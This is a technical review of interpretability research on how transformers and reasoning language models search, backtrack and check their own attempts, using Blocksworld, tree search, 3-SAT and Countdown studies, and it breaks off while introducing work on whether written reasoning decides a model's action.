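Search is easier to learn and to detect in game-playing networks than in language models. The Sokoban and chess networks receive the complete board before every move, and each square has its own place in the hidden state. Researchers therefore know where to look for a planned move, and the network can extend a plan from one square to the next. A language model receives the state as text, has to update it after every action, and may store the facts about one block across many tokens. In Mystery Blocksworld it also has to learn the rules from the prompt, whereas the game networks were trained on a single set of rules.

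The training also differs, because Leela's network learned to reproduce the choices of a search program that had already explored many lines of play. Training therefore rewarded it directly for getting the results of a search in one pass. Jenner and colleagues suggest that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the Sokoban network can keep extending the same plan from one move to the next without writing any of it down.

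The small graph-searching transformers are closer to language models in design, but they learned only one task, from prompts that listed every edge. A general model has to use the same layers for many tasks. It can also write the steps out, which is easier than searching in one pass. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to trace back from the goal in text, the models learned to solve star graphs twenty steps deep after only 20 training updates.

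## Search spread over the written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a search over thousands of forward passes, so each pass handles only one step. The simplest method is depth-first search. From the current state, the model takes an action it hasn't tried there and continues until it reaches the goal or a dead end. At a dead end, it goes back to the latest state that still has an untried action and takes that action.

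The three-block problem contains a short dead end. Suppose a model starts by picking up B. It can then put B back on the table, which returns it to the start, or stack B on C. Once B is on C, the only valid action is to lift it off again. A search that never revisits a state therefore has no new state to reach after picking up B and stacking it on C, so it has to go back to the start and unstack C from A.

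To search this way, the model needs a record of which actions it has already tried in each state along its current path. A conventional program keeps this record in a list, but a language model can look up its earlier attempts in its trace.

### Two attention heads that search a tree

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a small transformer that does depth-first search using a record of its own steps. They also proved that reinforcement learning can produce the same mechanism.

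The transformer explores a tree that it can't see in advance. Each node has either *k* branches leading down or none, and one of the leaves is the goal. On reaching a node, the model receives the node's name and a label that marks it as an internal node, a dead end (any leaf except the goal) or the goal. It then goes down a branch or back up to the parent. An attempt fails if the model goes up from the root, tries to go down from a leaf, or repeats an action at the same node. The only reward comes from reaching the goal.

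Each entry in the record contains the node the model left, the action it took, the node it reached and that node's label. The transformer reads this record with two attention heads:

- The action head looks for earlier departures from the current node and copies the actions the model took there.
- The label head looks for entries with the same label as the current node and copies that label, which indicates whether the node is a dead end.

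Two sets of output weights turn this information into a score for every action. With the weights that Yang and colleagues chose, the scores are

score(branch *i*) = (*q* · *u* − *r* · *v*) / *k* − *p* · *w*ᵢ

score(going back) = −*q* · *u* + *r* · *v*

Here *wᵢ* is the share of the action head's attention on entries where the model took branch *i*. The label head divides its attention between internal nodes (*u*) and dead ends (*v*), and *q*, *r* and *p* are positive weights. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

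If the heads attend only to matching entries, *u* is 1 at an internal node and *v* is 1 at a dead end. When the model has tried *m* branches at the current node, the action head splits its attention equally among them, so each tried branch loses *p*/*m*. On a first visit there are no earlier departures to find, so the action head attends to a placeholder at the start of the record, which doesn't affect the scores.

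### A node with three branches

Suppose there are three branches, with *q* and *r* both equal to 6 and *p* equal to 60. (These numbers are illustrative, not from the paper.) At an internal node, each branch starts with a score of 6/3 = 2, and going back scores −6. The branches already tried share a total penalty of 60.

| Situation | Untried branch | Tried branch | Going back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
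| No branches tried | 2 | – | −6 | any branch, about 33% each |
| One branch tried | 2 | −58 | −6 | either untried branch, about 50% each |
| Two branches tried | 2 | −28 | −6 | the untried branch, 99.97% |
| All three tried | – | −18 | −6 | going back, 99.998% |
| Dead end | −2 | – | 6 | going back, 99.9% |

At an internal node, going back always has the same low score. After the third attempt, every branch's score has dropped below it, so going back becomes the best choice. The network therefore doesn't need a separate component to count the branches and detect that none are left.

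The penalty must be large enough to work even when it is split across three branches. Going back beats a tried branch only if 2 − *p*/3 is below −6, so *p* must be more than 24. With a total penalty of 15, the model would still avoid repeats while an untried branch remained. But after it had tried all three, each branch would score −3, and the model would repeat one instead of going back.

Yang and colleagues' first theorem gives general conditions under which the model finds the goal. The penalty per branch, *p*/*k*, must be of the same order as *q* and *r* but exceed them by a sufficient margin. All three must also grow with the logarithm of *N*/*ε*, where *N* is the number of available node names and *ε* is the acceptable failure rate. The model then finds the goal with probability at least 1 − *ε*, wherever it is, in any tree of this kind up to a chosen depth.

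The example has the signs and ordering the theorem requires, with *p*/*k* at 20 and *q* and *r* at 6. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't determine the failure rate these weights guarantee, but the rate is easy to estimate directly. In a tree with four full levels of branching, the model may have to visit 80 dead ends before it reaches the goal. With a 0.1 per cent risk of error at each one and smaller risks at internal nodes, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Doubling all three weights would reduce the risk at each dead end to less than one in a million, so the weights can grow slowly even as trees become much larger.

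### How training on small trees produces the mechanism

Yang and colleagues' second and third theorems concern training. All the trainable weights start at zero, so the model at first chooses every action with equal probability. It trains on trees of depth 1, which have only a root and *k* leaves, and then on trees of depth 2. The training includes no examples of correct searches and does not identify which step caused a failure.

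On depth-1 trees, the model learns to go back from dead ends and avoid branches it has tried. It can't learn to leave an internal node whose branches have all failed, because the root is the only internal node and one of its branches always leads to the goal. On deeper trees, a model that chooses a wrong branch near the top therefore usually fails to reach the goal. With *k* branches at each node and a depth of *l*, the success rate is at most proportional to 1/*k*^(*l* − 1), the probability of guessing every branch above the last level correctly. With three branches and a depth of four, that probability is 1 in 27.

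In terms of the example, the penalty at this point prevents repeats but is too small to make going back the best option. The second stage of training fixes this by changing only the action head's output weights and freezing everything else. (One sentence in the paper attributes the failure to the label head's output weights. This appears to be a slip, since the same passage describes those weights as nearly correct and then freezes them.)

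After the second stage, the model succeeds with probability at least 1 − *ε* on trees up to any depth *L* chosen beforehand. The trees can be lopsided, although every training tree had all its leaves at the same depth. Preparing for deeper trees requires longer training because the failure rate on depth-2 trees has to fall to roughly *ε*/*k*^*L*. The theorem's limit on the number of training updates grows in proportion to *k*^*L*, so with three branches (*k* = 3), each additional level triples the limit, even though the training trees stay the same size.

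The proofs depend on strong simplifications. They fix most attention weights at zero, so one head can compare only nodes and the other only labels. In effect, the architecture already separates the two jobs, and training has to find the right weights for them. Every node has a unique name, and the vectors for different names are at right angles, which rules out confusion between nodes. The theorems also assume that *k* and *N* are sufficiently large and that training follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples.

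The environment helps with the search by labelling dead ends and taking the model to the parent node when it goes back. A language model searching in Blocksworld has to decide that an attempt has failed, recover the facts that held before it, and recognise when two descriptions refer to the same state. Yang and colleagues didn't look for the two heads in a pretrained language model.

The researchers tested the theory by training the simplified transformer on trees with three branches. It received 1,000 updates at depth 1 and 49,600 at depth 2, each based on 256 sampled attempts. They evaluated it on 128 random trees at each depth from 1 to 4 and report that the results broadly agree with the theory. Plots also show the weights approaching the predicted pattern. To speed up learning, they kept training the action head's attention in the second stage, so these runs don't test the exact procedure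 in the proof.

They also studied trees in which the goal is more likely to be down some branches than others. In one simulation, each branch was 0.9 times as likely as the one before, giving probabilities of about 37, 33 and 30 per cent. The reward shrank by a tenth with every step, which favoured shorter searches, and the model learned to try the most likely branch first. The mechanism needs only one change, which is to give untried branches different starting scores. If these were 18, 12 and 6 in the example, the model would take the first branch 99.8 per cent of the time, and the penalty would move it on to the second. (The total penalty would have to be higher, because the first branch now starts at 18.)

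This suggests that a model might combine action selection with search by using a preference to order the actions it tries and the record of past attempts to rule out those that failed. But in this model, the preference depends only on a branch's number, so it is the same at every node. In planning, it would have to depend on the current state and the goal.

### Separate heads for moving on and going back

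In August 2026, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das proved in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* that a two-layer transformer can perform depth-first search. The transformer receives the whole graph as input, and each token it generates contains the current node, its parent, its neighbours and a list of all the nodes visited so far.

A feed-forward block in the first layer counts the unvisited neighbours of the current node:

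*γ* = Σ (1 − visited*ⱼ*) · neighbour*ⱼ*, summing over all nodes *j*

It then computes ReLU(*γ*) − ReLU(*γ* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if there is at least one unvisited neighbour and 0 otherwise. For example, three unvisited neighbours give 3 − 2 = 1.

This number determines which attention head is active in the second layer. If it is 1, the traverse head finds an unvisited neighbour and moves there. If it is 0, the backtrack head finds the token from the model's first visit to the parent node and returns to that node. On a tree with *n* nodes, the full search takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, because the model crosses every edge once in each direction.

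| | Yang and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | hidden, explored step by step | given in the input |
| Memory of past attempts | spread over earlier entries | complete list in the latest token |
| Decision to go back | going back outscores the tried branches | a count of unvisited neighbours reaches zero |
| Return to the parent | done by the environment | done by the backtrack head |
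| Result | proof that training produces the mechanism | proof that suitable weights exist |

The construction by Dutta and colleagues also works on graphs with loops, which makes it closer to Blocksworld with four or more blocks. The list of visited nodes keeps the model from repeating a loop. But the proof involves no training and assumes hard attention. It also relies on multiplying parts of the hidden state together, which an ordinary transformer layer doesn't do directly in this way.

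Its memory also differs from a language model's. Each token it generates contains 6*n* + 3 numbers for a graph with *n* nodes, whereas each token a language model generates is one item from a fixed vocabulary. To keep an explicit list of visited states, a language model would have to write the list out in words.

### Why a long record can mislead the model

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out the order in which a search visits the nodes of a tree. The models did poorly on depth-first search when the record of visited branches was scattered across the text. Adding a list of the current node's visited branches at each step fixed the problem.

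One experiment tested how difficulty grows with the number of branches, using trees with one root and *k* leaves. If the model retrieves each past visit correctly with probability *r*, the probability that it gets all of them right is about *r*^*k*. At 99 per cent accuracy per branch, this gives 96 per cent for four branches but only 28 per cent for 128. The measured accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts, except at 128 branches.

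Even with the relevant facts in one place, the models had another problem in searches with harder decisions. Phua and colleagues' main experiment used 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every rule in a list is satisfied. Each rule lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. After every choice, a conventional program worked out the consequences and marked any contradiction. The model then had to choose the next assignment or go back to an earlier one.

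The decision to backtrack should depend only on the current state, because two searches that reach the same partial assignment have the same possible continuations. But training on complete search records rewards a model for using any clue that predicts the solver's next step. The model can therefore learn patterns in the path, such as what the solver tends to do after a certain sequence of choices, that don't indicate whether the current state can lead to a solution.

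To prevent this, Phua and colleagues let the model attend only to the original problem and a description of the current state at each decision, not to earlier decisions. They trained models with about six million parameters on 5,000 solver records and tested them on puzzles with 50 variables. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved when the text contained the full record and when it contained only the problem and the current state.

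| Model | Full record | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, trained on full records | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Restricted attention, trained on full records | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0 |
| Small network given features of the state | – | 99.2 |

The small network's result shows that the state contains enough information to solve nearly every puzzle. The model with ordinary attention had access to the same information but had learned to depend on the record around the state.

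Removing the record puts that model in a situation it never saw in training, which could explain part of its drop from 16.5 to 4.8 per cent. A second test by Phua and colleagues is therefore more convincing. It used 28,420 pairs of records that ended in the same state but had different histories. The model with restricted attention always favoured the same next action for both records in a pair. The models with ordinary attention did so for only 71 per cent of pairs. Some of the differences were in which variable to assign, where more than one choice may be reasonable, so they aren't all errors about going back.

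A separate test covered only the decision to continue or go back. The restricted model did equally well with and without the record, while the ordinary model did noticeably worse without it. Neither randomly deleting half of the earlier decisions during training nor keeping only the last three solved the problem. Adding a training penalty for inconsistent answers made the model more consistent, but only because it learned never to go back.

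Phua and colleagues attribute the restricted model's low score with the full record to token positions beyond the range seen in training. This explanation seems incomplete unless the solve-rate test used a different numbering system from the one they describe, which restarts with every decision and so shouldn't be affected by the length of the record.

These results are compatible with the mechanism proposed by Yang and colleagues, even though that mechanism depends on reading the past. A searcher needs to know what it has tried from the current state, but not the whole route that led there. In Yang and colleagues' model, the action head gets this information by attending only to earlier departures from the current node, and it couldn't avoid repeats without seeing them. In the 3-SAT experiment, Phua and colleagues put the same information in the description of the current state and block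 everything else. An outside program handles states where no alternatives remain.

The same general pattern appeared in Blocksworld, map-colouring problems and a parsing task. In all three, the models reacted to contradictions that a program had already exposed. In planning, this would be like backtracking after being told that an action's precondition is false. Recognising that a legal sequence of actions will fail later is harder, and Phua and colleagues tried to train a component to do it without any benefit. They didn't test pretrained language models, but they suggest that such models may have the same weakness when they search in their own reasoning, and that clearing old attempts from the context might help.

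### Training on failed attempts

Most written solutions that a model learns from contain only the successful path. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, published in July 2026, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding failed attempts would teach a model to recover from mistakes. Their training method, called Pyligent, has three stages:

1. The model learns from correct solutions.
2. It generates its own continuations from different points in those solutions, and a checking program marks which ones are valid.
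3. It trains on successful continuations, on failed ones that end with an instruction to go back, and on examples of how to continue after going back.

A backtrack instruction names an earlier step and gives a reason. The surrounding software then deletes everything after that step, much like the context clearing that Phua and colleagues propose. Because the model might otherwise repeat the mistake, the software leaves a short note with the reason, the first action of the failed attempt and the action where it went wrong. The note preserves the kind of information that the action head looks for in Yang and colleagues' model.

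Beresnev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,035 Blocksworld problems that a planning program had solved in at most 16 actions. They tested it on 2,740 problems, some of which needed more than twice as many actions. They counted a backtrack as "perfect" if it returned to the last correct step before the mistake.

| Training | Problems solved | Backtracks per problem | Perfect backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|
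| None | 0.0% | 113.85 | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions only | 29.4% | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| Pyligent | 50.4% | 4.54 | 14.4% |

Pyligent raised the success rate by 21 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. (The paper's abstract reports 13, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The untrained model's score shows that frequent backtracking is useless without good judgement about when to backtrack and where to return.

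Most of the improvement didn't come from backtracking during the test. Pyligent alone solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, and it backtracked at least once in only about 11 per cent of those successes, or roughly 3 per cent of all the test problems.

One possible reason is that learning from failures made the model better at avoiding bad actions. Another is that exploration gave it many more successful continuations to learn from. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a model on the extra successes without the failures, which the researchers didn't report doing for Blocksworld.

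Models also have relatively little need to backtrack in Blocksworld, because its actions are reversible and a model can usually repair a bad choice by adding more actions. Backtracking did become more common on harder problems. About half of Pyligent's successes on problems that needed 28 actions involved backtracking, but there were few such successes.

The benefit was much larger in a task designed to require backtracking. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to navigate a hidden graph while seeing only the moves available from its current node. It succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time when trained on correct paths, compared with 76.5 per cent when trained with Pyligent. Nearly half of Pyligent's backtracks returned to exactly the right place.

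In four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the notes about failed attempts improved the success rate. Tripling the amount of training on failures made the Pyligent models backtrack more accurately, but they usually solved fewer puzzles. After returning to the right step, a model still has to choose a better action than the one it took before.

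## How a model judges an attempt it has written

A model that searches in writing has to check whether its next action is valid, which depends on the action's preconditions, and whether a finished attempt has reached the goal. It also has to decide whether to abandon its current line of search, which depends on what could still follow.

A plan can consist entirely of valid actions and still not meet the goal. In the three-block problem, picking up B and stacking it on C are both valid actions, but they don't meet the goal and they lead to a dead end, so the model should go back. The goal isn't met after step 4 of the correct plan either, because B isn't on A yet, but in that case the model should carry on.

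### Checking a number against a target

The most detailed account of how a model checks a finished attempt comes from a study of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on this puzzle by reinforcement learning, following DeepSeek's recipe for R1. They rewarded the model for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning in the right format.

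Training made the model's output very regular, with one attempt and a verdict on each line. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it rejected 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 with "(not 28)" and accepted 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 with "(this works)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where to look for the check. An attempt in Countdown is also finished by the time the model judges it, so "not" means both that the attempt failed and that the model should try something else.

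The check seems to work like this:

1. Attention heads, mostly in the first half of the model's 36 layers, look back at the target number in the prompt.
2. When the result matches the target, they activate certain vectors in later feed-forward blocks.
3. These vectors push the hidden state towards words such as "success" and "yes", and the model writes "this works".

To find the heads, Lee and colleagues looked for those that put at least 10 per cent of their attention on the target when an attempt was correct. They found 33 out of 576. (An appendix says 25.)

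The feed-forward vectors took more work to find. The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum,

output = Σ *m*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ

where training fixes each vector *v*ⱼ and the current hidden state determines its weight *m*ⱼ. Lee and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the verdict from the hidden state just before the opening bracket. The probes were usually more than 90 per cent accurate after the first few layers. The researchers then picked the 50 vectors in each layer that were most similar to the probe's "solved" direction, and the 50 most similar to its "unsolved" direction. They converted these vectors into words with the model's own output step. Some of the "solved" vectors in later layers stood for words like "correctly" and "exactly", and some of the "unsolved" ones for "failed" and "impossible", often in Chinese.

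The logit lens shows how the model's verdict develops across layers. Averaged over correct attempts, "yes" is the top word at layers 31 and 32. "This" becomes the top word at layer 33 and reaches a probability of 0.98 at the last layer.

### Switching off parts of the check

Lee and colleagues then tested these components on 300 problems that the model had solved and verified correctly. They set some of the model's weights to zero whenever it was about to write a verdict, and counted how often it failed to accept a correct attempt.

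| Switched off | Share of all such components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Solved" vectors in layers 18 to 36 | 0.45% | verdict weaker, but "this" still the top word |
| "Solved" and "unsolved" vectors | 0.9% | verification fails more often |
| All 33 heads | 5.7% | verification almost always fails |
| Three heads in layer 17 | 0.5% | verification almost always fails |

In one example with a target of 62, the altered model wrote 68 − 11 + 5 = 57 + 5 = 62 and then rejected this attempt with "(not 62 − 11 + 5)". It repeated almost the same line, then tried other combinations. It could still do the arithmetic but no longer recognised that it had reached the target.

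Lee and colleagues report the effect of removing the "solved" vectors inconsistently. The final probability of "this" is 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in the figure and its caption, and 0.51 in an appendix caption, which puts "not" at 0.49. "This" is the most likely word in all three versions, but they differ in how close the model came to changing its verdict. In the figure, the runner-up is "yes" at 0.31 and "not" has only 0.03, so the model still strongly favours a positive verdict. In the appendix caption, positive and negative verdicts are almost equally likely. The figure is the better guide because it lists the probabilities word by word.

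Disabling the three heads sharply reduced the activity of most "solved" vectors, often to around zero or below. But removing the vectors didn't reverse the model's verdict, so the heads must also influence it in other ways.

Removing the "unsolved" vectors as well made verification fail more often, which may seem odd. Lee and colleagues explain this by the model's activation function, which gives inactive vectors a small negative weight instead of zero. This weight slightly reverses an inactive "unsolved" vector, which nudges the model towards "success".

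The number three also depends on how the researchers ranked the heads. They scored each head by how strongly its output weights would activate the "solved" vectors, then removed heads in that order until verification failed. With five other rankings, they had to remove between 8 and 17 heads to get the same result. For a sixth, the paper gives a count of 100 but lists only six heads. Only one head, number 14 in layer 17, appears in every list. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found critical components of the check, but not the whole circuit.

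### The same check in other models

To find out whether reinforcement learning had created this mechanism, Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples in the trained model's format. It could then solve Countdown problems too. Disabling all the heads that attend to the target again almost always stopped it from verifying, counting cases where it first rejected a correct attempt and then gave it as the answer anyway. Disabling only the three heads from layer 17 was less effective. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have concentrated an existing check into fewer heads.

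They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Instead of training a new probe, they transferred the old one using a linear map between the two models' vocabularies, and found similar "success" and "failure" vectors. The heads were much less localised. With a lower threshold of 5 per cent attention, 552 of the model's 1,920 heads qualified, and the smaller set they selected still contained 351, or 18 per cent of all heads. With the original 10 per cent threshold, the intervention fully succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of cases and partly succeeded in another 25 per cent.

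Even when the researchers disabled the larger sets of heads, the general model usually recovered. For example, it rejected a correct attempt, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger verification circuit. But if they disabled the heads only while the model wrote its verdict, as they describe for the first experiment, the same heads were working again by the time it wrote "Wait". The model could then have recovered by using those heads to check the attempt again. Keeping the heads disabled for the rest of the trace would show which explanation is right.

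### From a target number to a planning goal

Countdown is an unusually simple test of verification because the model only has to compare the result at the end of the line with the target in the prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that many other tasks probably require a model to check its answer against general knowledge instead.

A planning prompt also states the goal, but the outcome of a plan may not be written anywhere. In the three-block problem, the model has to check that A is on C and B is on A after the last action. The first fact became true at step 4 and the second at step 6. If the model has written out the final state, it can compare each goal fact with that text, much as in Countdown. Otherwise it first has to track the facts through the plan.

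The model would also have to combine the results for all the goal facts, or look for one that has no match. A head that promoted "success" whenever it found a single match would accept the unfinished plan after step 4, because "A is on C" matches part of the goal.

A model can compare an outcome with the goal correctly and still misjudge an attempt if it has worked out the outcome wrongly. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is correct, but the model calculates it as 113 and rejects it. A planning model that has one block in the wrong place could reject a good plan for the same reason, or accept a bad one. When the researchers added the "solved" direction to the hidden states on this problem, the model wrote that it had found the answer when it reached 52 instead of 46.

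Sometimes a model's answer shows no sign of a comparison. The seven-disk Tower of Hanoi answer from *BeyondBench* contains illegal moves, and for move 63 the model doesn't name a disk. It just states that all the disks have moved to peg C.

The closest evidence from a planning puzzle is in *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, which examines two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. Both solve it about 95 per cent of the time when they reason at length. Correcting mistaken checks in the models' written reasoning, or corrupting correct ones, affected the accuracy of the final solution. In these models, each feed-forward layer contains many blocks called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. A small set of experts had strong causal effects on verification, and the researchers could induce checking by combining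 those experts' outputs.

These results show that checks matter in a planning puzzle and that feed-forward components help to produce them, but they don't show how a model compares a state with a goal. To study that, researchers could run an experiment that no one appears to have done. They would give a model a finished Blocksworld plan and change one goal fact in the prompt, so that the correct plan becomes wrong. Patching between the two versions would show which heads carry the difference to the verdict. Varying the number of goal facts that hold would show how the model combines them. If the researchers then disabled the heads, they would also have to check that the model could still report where each block was. If it couldn't, they might have damaged its tracking of the state rather than its check of the goal.

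### Computing the right answer and missing the error

Models can fail to notice a mistake even when they can compute the correct result. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied this in *The Validation Gap* (2025), using four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model had to judge whether the solution to a short word problem was valid. The solutions ended in a sum and an answer, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

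| Text given to the model | Error |
|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | in the sum only |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | in the answer only |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | the same in both places |

Three of the four models usually noticed an error that appeared in only one place. The weakest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, noticed it about 60 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 12 per cent when the same wrong number appeared twice. The other models also had great difficulty with these repeated errors. Yet all four did the sums correctly every time when asked for the result.

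The models relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These attention heads respond when the digits in the sum match those in the answer, whether or not the sum is right. The researchers ran a model on texts with the same error in the sum and the answer, and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on texts where only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors.

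The order of the layers explains why the models didn't use their own arithmetic. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but probes could read the correct sum only in higher ones. By the time a model had computed that 5 + 8 is 13, it had already compared the two written numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues then took Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden state from layer 22, at the first digit of the sum, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by around 81 per cent (presumably percentage points, since it started at 12 per cent).

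A reasoning model may be able to get the same benefit by writing the sum out again before it gives a verdict, because written results re-enter the network at the bottom layer. In a planning trace, that would mean working out the final state from scratch. A model that only compares its conclusion with its earlier notes could accept a plan because it had written "C is clear" twice, even if C was never clear. However, the experiment tested only small models adding single digits.

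Larger models can also contain information about their mistakes that doesn't show clearly in their output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct traces from incorrect ones in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random correct trace higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text. But the models' own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of five for incorrect traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

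Yuan and colleagues interpret this as hidden awareness of errors. Part of the signal may reflect how hard a problem is, since the probe already scored 0.79 after the first reasoning step, when many traces may not yet contain a mistake. The researchers couldn't use the signal to correct the errors, and they describe it as diagnostic, not causal.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) avoids the problem of difficulty by inserting errors into the text. Probes detected these errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in five models, but didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. Asking the models to reason step by step left the probe's score unchanged, while accuracy on the corrupted problems fell to 1.2 per cent. One method of intervening when the probe detected an error, called replace-prior, broke correct traces almost as often as it fixed incorrect ones.

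By contrast, *COMPASS* (2026) reports that a few attention heads carry a correctness signal to the output. Its method first finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, then looks for heads that change the model's answer when researchers alter them. Many more heads encode the signal without having this effect, which may be why other interventions fail. But altering a head could change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that head to correct itself.

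Models may also write a correct check and then ignore it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) examines cases where a model made a mistake, corrected it while checking its work, and still gave the wrong answer. Steering the model to rely more on the written check fixed at most 51 per cent of these cases.

### What makes a model go back

Deciding to abandon a line of reasoning is different from detecting an error, and researchers have studied it mainly in general reasoning problems. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces from DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned to reason from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The labels included backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and adding knowledge. For each behaviour, they calculated

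*u* = (average hidden state where the behaviour occurs) − (average hidden state overall)

The researchers included the token just before each labelled passage, to capture the point where the model switches to the behaviour. For each model, they used the layer where, by a gradient-based estimate, adding the vector would most change the next-token prediction. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

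In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked earlier in the text for what triggers backtracking. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best steering vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The relevant information is therefore present before the model writes "wait".

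Ward and colleagues ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning model's base version, and extracted a vector from its hidden states at layer 10. This vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one from the reasoning model. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither made the base model backtrack, so training in reasoning seems to connect the representation to backtracking.

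The vector probably doesn't stand for the word "wait", because the base model's version doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". It is also an unreliable sign of backtracking, because it is active across much of the text, including places where the model continues without backtracking, and is sometimes absent when the model backtracks. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals the model combines.

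Their measure of backtracking is also rough, because they counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". When they read the sentences containing these words, they judged about 83 per cent to be real backtracking. Under strong steering, however, GPT-4o classified fewer than half of such sentences as backtracking. Steering may therefore have made the model write "wait" more often without always changing its approach. Random noise also had some effect, though much less than the vector.

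The concept underlying backtracking may be something like low confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a direction for confidence in three 32-billion-parameter models. This direction changed the probability of backtracking about as effectively as one extracted from examples of backtracking. Steering that began midway through a trace shortened it by up to 1,300 tokens or lengthened it by up to 2,500, with little loss of accuracy.

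Much of this apparent backtracking doesn't lead to a different answer. In about 87 per cent of traces, the models in that experiment considered only one answer but proposed it around eight times. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly reports that "wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought before the answer's probability jumps, and usually a second look at a solution the model has already found afterwards. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025), the features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" also lead to several behaviours, including starting again, recalling knowledge and double-checking.

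More backtracking does not generally mean better judgement. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and finds that incorrect traces contained more revision than correct ones, and more bursts of it late in the trace. Harder problems may cause both the revisions and the errors.

The results may also depend on how a model learned to reason. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports the idea that training teaches models when to use abilities they already have, but reports that models learn fundamentally different things from distillation than from reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues studied only distilled models, as did Venhoff and colleagues.

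None of these experiments tests whether the trigger responds to a dead end in a planning problem. The theoretical tree searchers go back when they have tried every branch or when the environment marks a dead end. A general sense of low confidence is a much cruder guide. It might make a model give up after step 4 of the three-block plan, when it should continue, or press on after stacking B on C, which is a dead end. Researchers could compare how strong the backtracking direction is at these two points, both with the hand empty and the goal not yet met. If it were stronger after the dead end across many problems, even when the model expressed no doubt in writing, that would suggest the trigger reflects the state of the plan.

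## Whether the written reasoning decides the action

The trace before a plan looks like the working that produced it, but there are three accounts of what the trace does:

- Computation: the model works out the action by writing the trace, so the action depends on the steps written there.
- Justification: the model settles on an action before it reasons in writing, then writes reasons for it.
- Context: the extra text helps the model, but not because of its literal meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a version of this view, in which tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that state need not match what the words mean in English.

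The accounts make different predictions about two kinds of experiment.

| Account | Researchers change a conclusion in the trace | Researchers steer hidden states before the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | the action changes to match | the action changes only if the trace does |
| Justification | the action stays the same | the action changes, and the model writes reasons for the new one |
| Context | the literal change matters little | the action may change with no matching change in the trace |

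Suppose a trace on the three-block problem contains "C is clear, so stack A on C", and someone changes it to "C isn't clear, so put A down". The model should now put A down if it uses the trace to choose its action, but should still stack A on C if the trace only justifies a choice it had already made.

### A decision that a probe can read in advance

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that models make before they reason. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks and a list of tools, and recorded whether the model called one. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing details or decline. BFCL mixed simple requests that a listed tool could meet with requests that none could.

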